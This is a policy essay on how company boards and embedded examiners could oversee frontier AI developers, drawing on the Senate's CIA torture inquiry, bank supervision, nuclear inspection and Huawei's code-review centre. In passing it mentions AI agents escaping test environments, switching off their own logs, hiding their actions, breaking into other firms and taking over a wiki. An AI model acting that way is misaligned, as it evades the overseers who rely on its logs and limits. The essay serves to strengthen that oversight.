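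The inspector general's work did help once. In February 2005 the CIA's director, Porter Goss, told the committee that the agency had carried out about eight of the report's ten recommendations. The inspector general's office counted five. Because of Goss's error, all the committee's members got to see the recommendations, though not the rest of the report.

That month's hearing came too late for most of the detainees, because by the end of 2004 the CIA had finished interrogating most of the 39 people on whom it used the techniques. When the committee's Democrats asked for an investigation in March 2005, the Republican majority refused. Rockefeller asked the CIA that month whether it had videotaped interrogations, and the official briefing him did not reveal that tapes existed. On 8 November the Senate rejected a proposal for an independent commission by 55 votes to 43, and the CIA destroyed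 the tapes the next day.

Republicans on the committee disputed the claim that the CIA had kept it uninformed. In a passage of their reply quoted in *Shorter GOP Intelligence*, a critical blog post by emptywheel, they argue that the agency had provided information in hearings, briefings and notifications from early on. Even if that is true, it settles little, because a committee can know that an agency holds prisoners without knowing how it questions them. According to Adler and colleagues, the committee asked specifically about the first detainee's interrogation in 2002, and nobody told it that officials were considering harsher methods.

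### Six million pages

The committee learned about the tapes from the *New York Times* in December 2007. The CIA's new director, Michael Hayden, assured members that cables from the detention sites described the interrogations just as well, and offered to let staff read them. Rockefeller, by then chairman, sent two staff members, who spent months of nights and weekends reading thousands of cables. They found conditions "far different and far more harsh" than the CIA had described, according to *Feinstein Statement on Intel Committee's CIA Detention, Interrogation Report* (Feinstein, 2014).

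The committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to examine the whole programme. From then until late 2012, a small group of staff reviewed more than six million pages of cables, emails, memos and other records. The resulting study, which ran to more than 6,700 pages, concluded that the CIA had actively avoided or impeded congressional oversight. According to LSE (2014), one appendix takes 37 pages to list inaccurate testimony that the CIA gave the committee on a single day in April 2007. According to leaked conclusions in the Star Tribune, the CIA had also hindered its own inspector general.

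The staff interviewed no CIA officials for the study. The Justice Department had widened a criminal investigation in August 2009, so the CIA would not make employees appear while they were in legal jeopardy. The committee's Republicans withdrew the next month, arguing that the criminal investigation would interfere with the study. The committee approved the study in December 2012 by a vote of 9 to 6.

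John Brennan, who became the CIA's director in 2013, called an early version of the committee's report "not objective" and a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The committee's staff did not interview officials themselves, which is a real weakness because officials could not explain what they had meant in an email or what they had known at the time. But the staff had records of interviews by the inspector general and the CIA's oral historians. They also relied mostly on what CIA employees had written to one another at the time, which is hard to dismiss as the committee's invention.

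### The dispute over the committee's computers

The committee had wanted the documents delivered to its own offices, as in earlier investigations. The CIA insisted that committee staff read them at a building it leased in northern Virginia. It agreed to provide a separate computer network that no CIA employees except technicians could enter, and the technicians could not pass on what they saw. The CIA also hired contractors to read every page before the committee did, and it supplied no index.

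In 2010 the staff noticed that documents they had received were missing. By Feinstein's account, CIA personnel denied removing anything, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. About 920 documents or pages were missing, and the CIA apologised.

That year the staff also found drafts of an internal CIA summary of the same records, now called the Panetta Review after the director of the time. In it, the agency acknowledged significant wrongdoing. In its official response to the study in 2013, the CIA disputed some points that its own review had accepted. By then most of the drafts had disappeared from the network, so staff carried a printed portion to the Senate. The committee had agreed that the CIA would review documents before they left the building. Feinstein says the staff made the same redactions the CIA would have made,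 but skipping the review gave the CIA a grievance.

In January 2014 Brennan told Feinstein that the CIA had searched the committee's computers, including the drive that held its own work and messages. The CIA's acting general counsel then reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and the study names him more than 1,600 times. The CIA's inspector general separately referred the search to the Justice Department, which did not open a case on either referral. Feinstein's speech gave one side of the dispute, but the inspector general later supported her on the main points, finding that the CIA had improperly accessed the computers and lacked enough evidence to accuse the staff.

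### What the public could read

The committee voted 11 to 3 in April 2014 to seek publication of the study's findings and a summary of about 500 pages. The CIA, whose conduct the summary condemned, prepared the redactions. According to Adler and colleagues, the redactions were exceptionally broad and covered facts the government had already declassified elsewhere. Negotiations lasted until 9 December. Feinstein chose not to seek release of the full study because that would have delayed the summary, so the full study stayed classified.

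The two sides had agreed at the start, in 2009, to leave out the most obvious secrets: the names of junior CIA staff and of the countries that hosted detention sites. A developer and an outside examiner could likewise agree on a short list of protected details before the work begins, when neither knows which redactions would be convenient.

### Lessons for a company's board

A chief executive may have good reason to tell only the safety committee's chair about a dangerous finding, at least for a few days. But a chair who can't consult anyone is in Rockefeller's position. The committee's rules could let the chair bring one staff member and one other director to any restricted briefing, and could end the restriction after 14 days unless the committee votes to extend it. The other members would need to know that a restriction exists, even if they don't yet know what it covers. The chair should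 also put any doubts in writing on the day of the briefing, so that managers can't later describe silence as approval. The committee should have a subcommittee with security clearances in place before any classified finding arises.

The Senate committee learned more from the cables than from five years of briefings. A board can get the same benefit if its internal auditors check managers' reports against engineers' messages and agent logs. Two people could do this every month, as two did in 2008, and they would not need to suspect anyone of lying.

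If the committee opens an investigation, it should keep its own copy of the evidence on a system that managers can't access, with a numbered list of everything it has received. Senate staff noticed that documents were missing because they happened to know the material. The company should also have to stop deleting relevant records as soon as any director asks for an investigation. If the duty starts only when a majority agrees, someone can destroy the records while the directors are debating, or just after they vote no.

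Company lawyers who advised on a project should not handle complaints against the people investigating it. When the CIA's acting general counsel accused Senate staff of breaking the law, he may have believed it, but his part in the programme they were investigating made the accusation look like retaliation. A safety committee can avoid this conflict by hiring a law firm that has never worked for the managers.

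The head of internal audit should be free to tell the directors at once that a complaint exists, even though managers may dispute whether it is serious enough for the committee. The inspector general used the same freedom in 2019. American law allows 21 days before a complaint reaches Congress, which would be too long for a company whose agents can break into another firm over a weekend.

### Where the comparison breaks

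Intelligence agencies depend on legislators for their money and legal authority, but a divided legislature finds it hard to use this influence. In 2005 and 2006, Congress did not pass an intelligence authorisation bill, the annual law that sets the agencies' policies. It then passed one that would have limited the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but President Bush vetoed it in March 2008 and the House failed to override him. Unless a founder controls the directors' seats, a company's board can order the chief executive to stop a practice, and dismiss one who refuses, without having to pass a law.

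Directors also have a stronger claim to documents. The CIA refused to hand over the final Panetta Review because it was part of internal deliberations. Managers of a Delaware company can't decide on their own to withhold even legal advice from a director.

Boards are weaker at finding things out. They get most of their information from managers they hired, and a director who exposes a bad chief executive also exposes the board's mistake in hiring that person. In Congress, members of the other party have a motive to look for failures, but few boards have a minority like that. Party rivalry has drawbacks, as the Republicans' withdrawal from the study showed, but in 2005 it was the minority that kept asking for an investigation.

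A company's safety committee also rarely has its own investigators. Daniel Jones, who led the Senate study, spent more than six years on it and wrote thousands of its pages. Part-time directors could not do that much work, which is another reason to give the committee permanent staff.

When the CIA refused to answer Feinstein's questions about the search, she described the search publicly on the Senate floor, where the Constitution protects what members say. A director who publicly disclosed a company's secrets could be sued. Directors therefore need to know in advance which outside authority they can take a dispute to. OpenAI's directors can already go to California's attorney general.

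## What supervision of banks, nuclear plants and telecoms equipment shows

Legislators who supervise intelligence agencies work from outside and have to ask for documents. By contrast, government inspectors work on site at American banks and nuclear plants, and in 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened a centre in England where inspectors could read its source code. All of these inspectors see secrets they are not allowed to publish. The banking and nuclear inspectors have missed or tolerated serious dangers, and investigators later worked out why.

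| Inspectors | Who pays | What they can see | Who gets the findings | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners | Banks, largely through fees that the regulators set | Almost any record or employee | The bank's managers and directors, in confidence | The regulators |
| Resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Plant operators, through fees that the NRC sets | Almost the whole plant | The operator and, except for security matters and trade secrets, the public | The NRC |
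| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) | Plant operators, through membership dues | The plant and its staff at work | The operator's chief executive, in confidence | Nobody at INPO |
| Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) | Huawei | Source code of Huawei equipment used in Britain | British officials and network operators; the public gets an annual report | Nobody at the centre; ministers, under a 2021 law |

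In every case, the inspected companies pay for their own inspection. But a bank can't cut its examiners' budget or replace them with friendlier ones, so paying them gives it little influence.

### Examiners inside banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises their parent companies and some state banks. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on site all year. They question staff, read internal documents and judge how well managers control risk.

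Examiners send a bank formal findings on weaknesses they want fixed. The Federal Reserve calls these "matters requiring attention", or "matters requiring immediate attention" if urgent. Examiners also grade the bank from 1 to 5, and directors receive a report on each examination. In 2021 the Federal Reserve began addressing most findings to senior managers, and sending them directly to the board only if they concerned the board's own duties or managers had failed to act.

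Bank examiners' findings legally belong to the regulator, so the bank may not publish them. Regulators keep them secret mainly because news of a bad grade could make depositors withdraw their money, causing the failure the examiners were trying to prevent.

This secrecy also makes it hard to judge the examiners. Parajon Skinner (2024), in *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision*, writes that people commonly call the Federal Reserve's supervisory judgments "secret lore", and that courts rarely review them. Tahyar (2025), a lawyer who advises banks, told a House committee that examiners need to be more accountable now that they assess matters of opinion, such as the quality of a bank's management. Banks would benefit from weaker examiners, but Tarullo (2026), who once led the Federal Reserve's work on supervision, makes a related complaint that the banking agencies have never set out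 even a moderately specific principle to guide supervision.

### JPMorgan's hidden portfolio

In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies repay their debts. Traders in London had built the position in a unit meant to invest the bank's spare deposits. The OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank, roughly ten times as many people as METR has inside Anthropic.

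A Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC, even as the portfolio grew tenfold in 2011 and tripled in early 2012. The examiners learned how serious the problem was only after journalists wrote about the trades in April 2012.

They had missed several chances to find out sooner. In 2010 the OCC told the bank to document the unit's investment decisions better, but didn't check whether the bank complied. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its main risk limit. The bank then introduced a new model that roughly halved the measured risk, which ended the breach on paper. It told the OCC about both the breach and the model, and the OCC asked no questions. The unit broke its various limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

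The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that the New York Fed had also identified risks in the unit and planned to examine it, but never did. A reorganisation in 2011 had reassigned staff who knew about the unit. Supervisors often rotate examiners to keep them from growing too close to a bank, and the OCC limits its lead examiners to five years at one bank. But when staff move, as they did at the New York Fed, their successors may not know which questions are still open.

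The bank's directors were also badly informed. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that senior managers had withheld critical information from the board's audit committee while they worked out how large the losses were. JPMorgan paid $920 million in September 2013 to settle with four American and British regulators.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

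Unlike the examiners at JPMorgan, those at SVB had recorded many of the problems. According to the Federal Reserve's account of its supervision, 31 findings were still open at the end of 2022. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that this was about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but concluded that its own supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. SVB had broken its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, but examiners issued no formal finding on that risk until November 2022. They started drafting an enforcement agreement in August 2022 and had not delivered it when the bank failed seven months later.

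Like JPMorgan, SVB changed how it measured a risk that was over its limit. In April 2022 it altered its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, and its interest-rate risk appeared to fall.

A second review, which the consultancy Starling carried out for the Federal Reserve, found that supervisors knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced the first results in September 2026 (Bowman, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). She attributed the supervisors' delay in acting partly to a "culture of risk aversion", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right, and it was unclear who had the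 authority to decide.

The 2023 review partly blamed a 2018 law and the looser supervision that followed, but Bowman says neither the 2018 changes nor any order from her predecessor Randal Quarles caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the new review of rewriting history and had earlier objected to Starling's connections with Quarles. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the Federal Reserve had not released Starling's full report when Bowman announced the findings. Both reviews found, however, that supervisors saw the danger and were slow to act.

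Bowman has since introduced monthly reports in which examiners can take concerns straight to senior supervisors. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that she also plans to put five regional leaders in charge of supervision and to use fewer committees, which she said had become "a source for plausible deniability". A company's safety committee could provide the same deniability if engineers, executives and directors can each assume that one of the others made the decision.

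Another of the Federal Reserve's changes could slow examiners down. According to FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*, staff who want to act against an unsafe practice must now believe that it creates "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to the bank's finances. Bowman argues that examiners used to spend too much time on minor procedures, and she may be right, given that one bank had 31 open findings. But the test requires some idea of what is normal. Nobody has that for a new AI model, so a board that copied the wording could rarely act before an accident.

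Depositors and investors did not know about the 31 findings. Shearman & Sterling note that the Federal Reserve published the confidential papers only after the bank had failed. Secrecy is justified in banking because disclosure could cause a run, but an AI developer has no depositors. It could publish the number and age of its examiners' open findings without describing them.

### Resident inspectors and INPO

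The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear plant. Its regulations give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and an operator's staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. If the inspectors find something serious, the NRC can fine the operator, shut the plant or revoke its licence. The NRC publishes most inspection reports but withholds security details and manufacturers' trade secrets.

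The US nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate, INPO, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Operators feared that another accident anywhere in the country could end nuclear power for all of them. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other operators' plants inspects each plant and grades it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

INPO gives the grade to the operator's chief executive in confidence. The chief executives also hear one another's grades at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose own businesses depend on every plant being safe. The grades also affect what operators pay the industry's mutual insurer, which requires them to belong to INPO.

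INPO can't shut a plant, and a chief executive can ignore it for a while. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a harsh assessment of its management, and the chairman and the president soon left. INPO was more effective once the NRC had acted. The case also suggests that a confidential grade should go to the directors from the start, because a chief executive who dislikes the grade has little reason to show it to them.

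### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers repairing cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found by chance that acid had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the hole had an area of 20 to 30 square inches and went through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's high-pressure water, and it was not designed to do so.

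The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, and some of it had leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid. Experts had known for years that this could happen. Argonne National Laboratory's *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* says that in 1993 the industry concluded severe corrosion was unlikely because someone would notice a leak first, and that the NRC agreed. The inspectors and the company they inspected therefore relied on the same untested assumption. An AI developer and its examiner could make a similar mistake if both assume that a monitoring system would detect an escaping agent.

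There had been signs of a leak. Rust particles kept clogging air filters inside the reactor building, and photographs from 2000 showed rusty streaks on the lid. Staff had proposed cutting larger openings to inspect and clean the lid properly, but the plant postponed the work several times. The resident inspectors were allowed to go almost anywhere, but the lid is accessible only when the reactor is shut down. Like the examiners at JPMorgan, they relied heavily on the company's account of what they couldn't easily see.

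In 2001, after cracked nozzles were found at another plant, the NRC asked operators to inspect theirs. It drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down by 31 December. FirstEnergy, the owner, wanted to wait for its planned refuelling stop in the spring, and the NRC dropped the order in return for a shutdown in mid-February. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation to the NRC by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, which campaigns against nuclear power, argued that the agency's weak enforcement had put safety at undue risk. The NRC's inspector general largely agreed, finding that the agency's wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced its decision.

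GAO, Congress's audit office, also found in *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) that the NRC had underestimated the risk of letting the plant run, and that even this underestimate was higher than the level it normally accepted. The NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, so its staff had to decide what counted as dangerous while the company was explaining what a shutdown would cost.

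INPO did no better at preventing the corrosion, but it was frank afterwards. It told operators in a confidential report that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety and that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned of this only because someone leaked the report to the New York Times, according to Ideastream Public Media (2002). INPO might have been less frank in a public report, but people living near other plants had a strong interest in the warning.

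The Davis-Besse plant stayed shut for two years. FirstEnergy later paid the NRC a fine of more than $5 million, and another $28 million to settle criminal allegations that it had misled the agency in 2001. A task force gave the NRC 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two (NRC, *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). The agency kept checking the plant's safety culture and reviewed 20 outside assessments before declaring itself satisfied in 2009 (NRC).

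### Reading Huawei's source code

Britain let its phone companies buy Huawei equipment but worried that China might use it for spying or sabotage. Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, so that inspectors could search its source code for weaknesses. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but the staff held the highest level of British security clearance and did work that Huawei could not see in full, as cleared citizens do at a foreign-owned defence contractor.

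In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that the inspectors were Huawei employees. The government kept the arrangement but gave the intelligence agency GCHQ a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff. It also created an oversight board with members from government, the phone companies and Huawei. The board's chair came from GCHQ and later from its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Every year, the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The 2020 audit found no major concern, according to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

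In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". Two years later, in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18, the board told the government's National Security Adviser that it could provide "only limited assurance".

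One reason was that the inspectors could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in the phone networks. When they turned Huawei's source code into software that a machine could run, the result did not reliably match what Huawei had delivered.

The board again gave only limited assurance in 2019. Li and Soo reported that it blamed the flaws on poor engineering and ruled out Chinese state interference as the cause. In 2020 the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. Converge Digest quotes the board as saying it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its planned repairs.

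The centre's inspectors found many flaws, and its oversight board published conclusions that embarrassed Huawei, even though Huawei executives sat on the board. This is good evidence that a company can pay for an honest inspection, provided someone else controls the senior appointments and the report. But the inspections did not get the flaws fixed, and neither the centre nor its board could order Huawei to improve its engineering or stop phone companies from buying the equipment.

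The government decided in July 2020 to ban new purchases of Huawei equipment for 5G networks and to have the company's equipment removed from them by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was American sanctions, which would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips that the NCSC did not think it could vouch for. A 2021 law gave ministers the power to make the ban binding. By then the oversight board had been reporting limited assurance for three years.

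### Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedding examiners in AI companies and cited bank examiners as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what its examiners know. According to Clubic, Anthropic argues that regulators place examiners inside large banks because a large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer. Anthropic acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect.

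The comparison with bank supervision is weakest on what happens after an examiner finds a problem. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or force changes in its management, and in extreme cases can close it. The examiners Amodei proposed could only investigate and report. Hill said that if a developer chooses its examiners, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department (ifeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026)). Anthropic has since agreed that METR can publish its findings without a veto, a power that neither compliance departments nor bank examiners have.

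Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for several developers, agreed that outside examiners have no veto. He told CNBC that they can record risks the developer missed and so force it to make an informed decision. This helps if the people deciding are cautious, but they can still act recklessly after being told of the risks.

Hill also pointed out that bank supervision has failed to prevent major collapses, and SVB's examiners had all the powers she listed. Giving METR the same powers wouldn't ensure that it used them. It would face the same pressure to be certain before acting, especially if wrongly stopping a training run could cost the developer hundreds of millions of dollars.

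Bank examiners also have a less-noticed advantage, which is that lying to them is a crime. Lying to the NRC is a crime too, as the FirstEnergy case showed. If an Anthropic manager misled a METR researcher, the company would generally have broken an agreement and damaged its reputation, but it would face few other consequences.

Funding is another difference. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic itself pays for Accenture's evaluation, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Experience in other industries supports that view. Under a pooled scheme, every developer would pay a compulsory fee and someone else would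 assign the examiners, as the NRC assigns its inspectors.

### What does not carry over

An NRC inspector can compare what she sees with a written limit. The rules for reactors like Davis-Besse allow no leakage through the reactor vessel, so the plant would have had to shut down if anyone had known that the lid was leaking. Bank examiners also have some fixed limits, such as minimum capital requirements, but Tarullo's criticism shows that much of their work still rests on judgement.

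AI examiners have almost nothing like this. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded examiners should see or how they should report it. If METR found that agents had tried to leave their test environment 40 times in a month, there would be no rule on whether the acceptable number is zero, 10 or 100, so managers could argue about what is acceptable after seeing the count. A board could at least set a limit beforehand, which the NRC had failed to do for shutdowns.

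Inspectors also learn by examining similar things repeatedly. When workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, the United States had about 100 reactors, most of them decades old, and operators could learn from a crack at another plant. Banks make similar loans year after year. But frontier developers release a new model every few months, and each may fail in a way that no earlier one did. The developers' computer systems change less, so examiners can learn more from repeated tests of the sandboxes, access controls and logs that successive models share.

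INPO's peer pressure would be hard to reproduce too. Most American nuclear operators were local monopolies when they founded it, so they lost no customers by sharing safety lessons with each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and some think slowing down would let a less careful rival take the lead. A disaster at one company would hurt them all, as it would in the nuclear industry, but so far they have been warier than nuclear operators of telling each other how their systems work. They also have no established mutual insurer that raises a developer's premiums when its safety grade falls.

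A nuclear operator needs a licence and a bank needs a charter, and the government can revoke either. A frontier developer does not need a licence from any American agency to train a model. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale in Europe, but its power over training is doubtful. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, proposes a new regulator with bank-style supervisors inside each developer (Hughes, in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*). Hill warns that constant supervision is expensive and could protect large companies from smaller competitors, which would find it harder to afford.

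### What a board can borrow now

A safety committee can give its examiner some of a bank examiner's power without waiting for a regulator. It could decide that a written warning from the examiner pauses the work in question until the committee votes, for up to five days. The examiner would not need to be certain, because the pause would be short and the directors would decide what happened next. An examiner who raised too many false alarms would lose the committee's trust, and the committee could shorten the pause or require two signatures.

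The committee should also set a deadline for managers to fix each finding and a consequence for missing it. Suppose an examiner reports on 1 March that agents can switch off their own logs, and managers have 30 days to fix it. If the finding is still open on 31 March, no new training run that relies on those logs could start without the committee's written permission. SVB's examiners had to decide to escalate, and for months they didn't. Under this rule, escalation would happen automatically unless the committee decided to stop it.

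JPMorgan and SVB both made a risk look smaller by changing how they measured it. A developer can do the same by replacing a test that its model has started to fail. Sometimes the new test is better, since AI tests go out of date. The committee could therefore require the company to run both the old and new tests for three months and report both results. It could treat the worse result as correct until the examiner agrees to the change.

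An examiner should also confirm that the model it tested is the one the company uses. It can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with that of the model in use. The examiner would need to check the filters around the model and the tools its agents can use separately, because the fingerprint doesn't cover them. HCSEC's inspectors spent years trying to match the software they tested to the software in use because Huawei's way of building software made the comparison hard, but an AI developer can plan for this check from the start.

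Hughes suggests adapting the annual stress tests in which large banks must show that they could survive a severe recession. A developer would have to show that its staff could override or shut down its systems in an emergency scenario they had not seen in advance. The examiner could choose a night or a weekend and time how long the engineers took to stop every agent. Hughes would also move lead supervisors to a different developer after three years, because AI changes faster than banking. If a board does this, the old and new examiners should overlap for a few months, so that the old one can pass on unanswered questions as well as files.

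## Checking whether the oversight works

A developer can have a safety committee, an internal auditor and an embedded examiner while its managers make the same decisions they would have made without this oversight. From outside, such a company looks much like a well-supervised one, because both can publish a committee charter and a list of members. To tell them apart, a director, investor or official needs evidence of specific occasions when oversight changed a decision.

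### Four tests

| Test | Evidence to ask for | How a company could pass without real oversight |
|---|---|---|
| The committee changed a decision | The managers' proposal, dated before the meeting; the committee's decision; a record of what the company then did | Managers ask for more than they want and let the committee trim it |
| Managers fixed a problem on time | The examiner's original finding and deadline; a retest by someone who did not make the repair | Managers fix the easy problems and get extensions for the serious ones |
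| A report reached the committee unedited | The author's own copy, to compare with the committee's | Managers persuade the author to soften the report before finishing it |
| A member dissented and kept the seat | Minutes that record the dissent; the list of members a year or two later; an interview with anyone who left | One member objects only when the vote is already certain |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee partly meets the test of whether oversight changes decisions. Zico Kolter testified under oath that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. But OpenAI hasn't published the launch dates its managers originally proposed, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee held a model back for a day or two months.

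A committee that rarely changes anything may still be doing its job. If managers expect it to refuse a weak safety case, they will strengthen the case before submitting it. A director can check this by asking to see proposals that managers withdrew or rewrote after questions from the committee's staff. If there are none, and the committee has approved everything for two years, its approval is probably a formality.

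Directors should see every open finding, with its severity and age, because totals can obscure the serious ones. A company that fixes 45 of 50 problems on time can report a 90% success rate even if the other five let AI agents escape. Directors also need proof of repairs, because identifying a problem doesn't ensure that it gets fixed. Examiners had recorded many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems before it failed.

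*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that none promised to let outside examiners write their reports without interference. A later contract can offer better terms than the framework, as METR's current one with Anthropic does. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November reports, so the public can't compare the published versions with the full ones, but Anthropic's directors could.

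OpenAI's history gives board members reason to doubt that they can dissent and keep their seats, since Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost theirs in the deal that brought Sam Altman back. If Paul Christiano votes against a release that managers want and is still on the committee a year later, other members will have more reason to believe that they can do the same.

Directors can ask for all of this evidence. Shareholders can demand minutes and board papers, which may show a changed decision or a dissent, but not whether somebody edited a report before it reached the board. A state official could subpoena both the original and the edited report.

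### What a sample of incident files can show

An examiner can also check whether managers kept serious incidents from the committee by reading the company's incident files. Suppose there were 200 incidents last year, and five were serious enough that the committee should have heard about them. The examiner reads 60 files chosen at random, which leaves 140 unread. The chance that all five serious files are among the unread ones is

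140/200 × 139/199 × 138/198 × 137/197 × 136/196 ≈ 0.16

The examiner therefore has about an 84% chance of seeing at least one of the five. She would have to read 90 files to raise that chance to 95%.

A sample of 60 will contain one or two of the five on average, and she has about a 1 in 460 chance of seeing all five. If she finds one serious incident that the committee never heard about, she should read the remaining files before calling it an isolated mistake. At an hour per file, one person could read all 200 in five weeks.

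Now suppose that nobody logged two of the five serious incidents. The log then has 198 files, three of them on serious incidents, and the chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one of those three falls to about 66%. The examiner could read every file and still not find the two unlogged incidents.

In this example, the log is 99% complete but omits 40% of the serious incidents. Something similar could easily happen at a real company, because staff have the most reason to leave out incidents that embarrass them, and an AI agent that hides its actions may cause an incident that nobody notices.

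### Checking the log first

An examiner who starts from the log can find careless or false entries, but not missing ones. To find missing entries, she has to start from other records and check that each event in them also appears in the log. Financial auditors look for unrecorded debts the same way, starting from suppliers' invoices instead of the company's ledger.

A frontier developer has several suitable records. The system that assigns chips to jobs should list every large test and training run, including those that staff stopped early. Network equipment records connections to outside servers, and other organisations send complaints when an agent breaks into their systems. The examiner should get these records directly from the people or systems that produce them, because the team that keeps the incident log could omit the same events from the log and from any records it hands over.

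She should also search for incidents that staff filed under another name. OpenAI did not treat its agents' takeover of a German wiki as a security incident, so a search limited to security incidents could have missed it. Numbering the log entries consecutively also helps, provided that nobody can delete one without leaving a gap.

The examiner can then estimate how many serious events are missing from the log. Suppose she finds 20 in network records and outside complaints before she opens the log, and the log contains 16 of them. That suggests it contains about 80% of all serious events. If it lists 40 serious events, the true total is about 50, so about ten are missing. She has already found four of those, so about six remain unknown.

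Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that an event's presence in one record doesn't affect its chance of being in the other, which is rarely true of AI incidents. Both records tend to include noisy break-ins and omit quiet ones, so the real number of missing events is probably higher than the estimate. If the estimate is already high, the company should repair its logging before the examiner spends weeks on a sample.

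### What published ratings measure

Most investors and officials can't inspect a developer's files, so they may rely on published ratings. Stelling and her co-authors did their study at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Governance makes up a quarter of the total score, and board-level oversight is a fifth of governance. Half of the oversight score depends on whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk, and the other half on whether another body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, also provides oversight. A board committee therefore counts for only 2.5% of the total. OpenAI scored 90% for its committee, which contributed about two points to its overall score of 33%.

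The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers more than written frameworks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. The table shows its governance grades beside the framework scores.

| Company | Overall framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Governance score | Score for a board committee | Governance grade (Future of Life Institute) |
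|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | C |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 38% | 0% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | C- |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | F |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10% | 18% | 90% | Not graded |

The other four companies in the framework study, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Cohere, scored between 7% and 23% on governance and no more than 10% for a board committee. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

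Companies could raise their low governance scores by adopting provisions their peers have already written. A company that copied the best provision on each governance criterion would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's, scored zero on internal audit.

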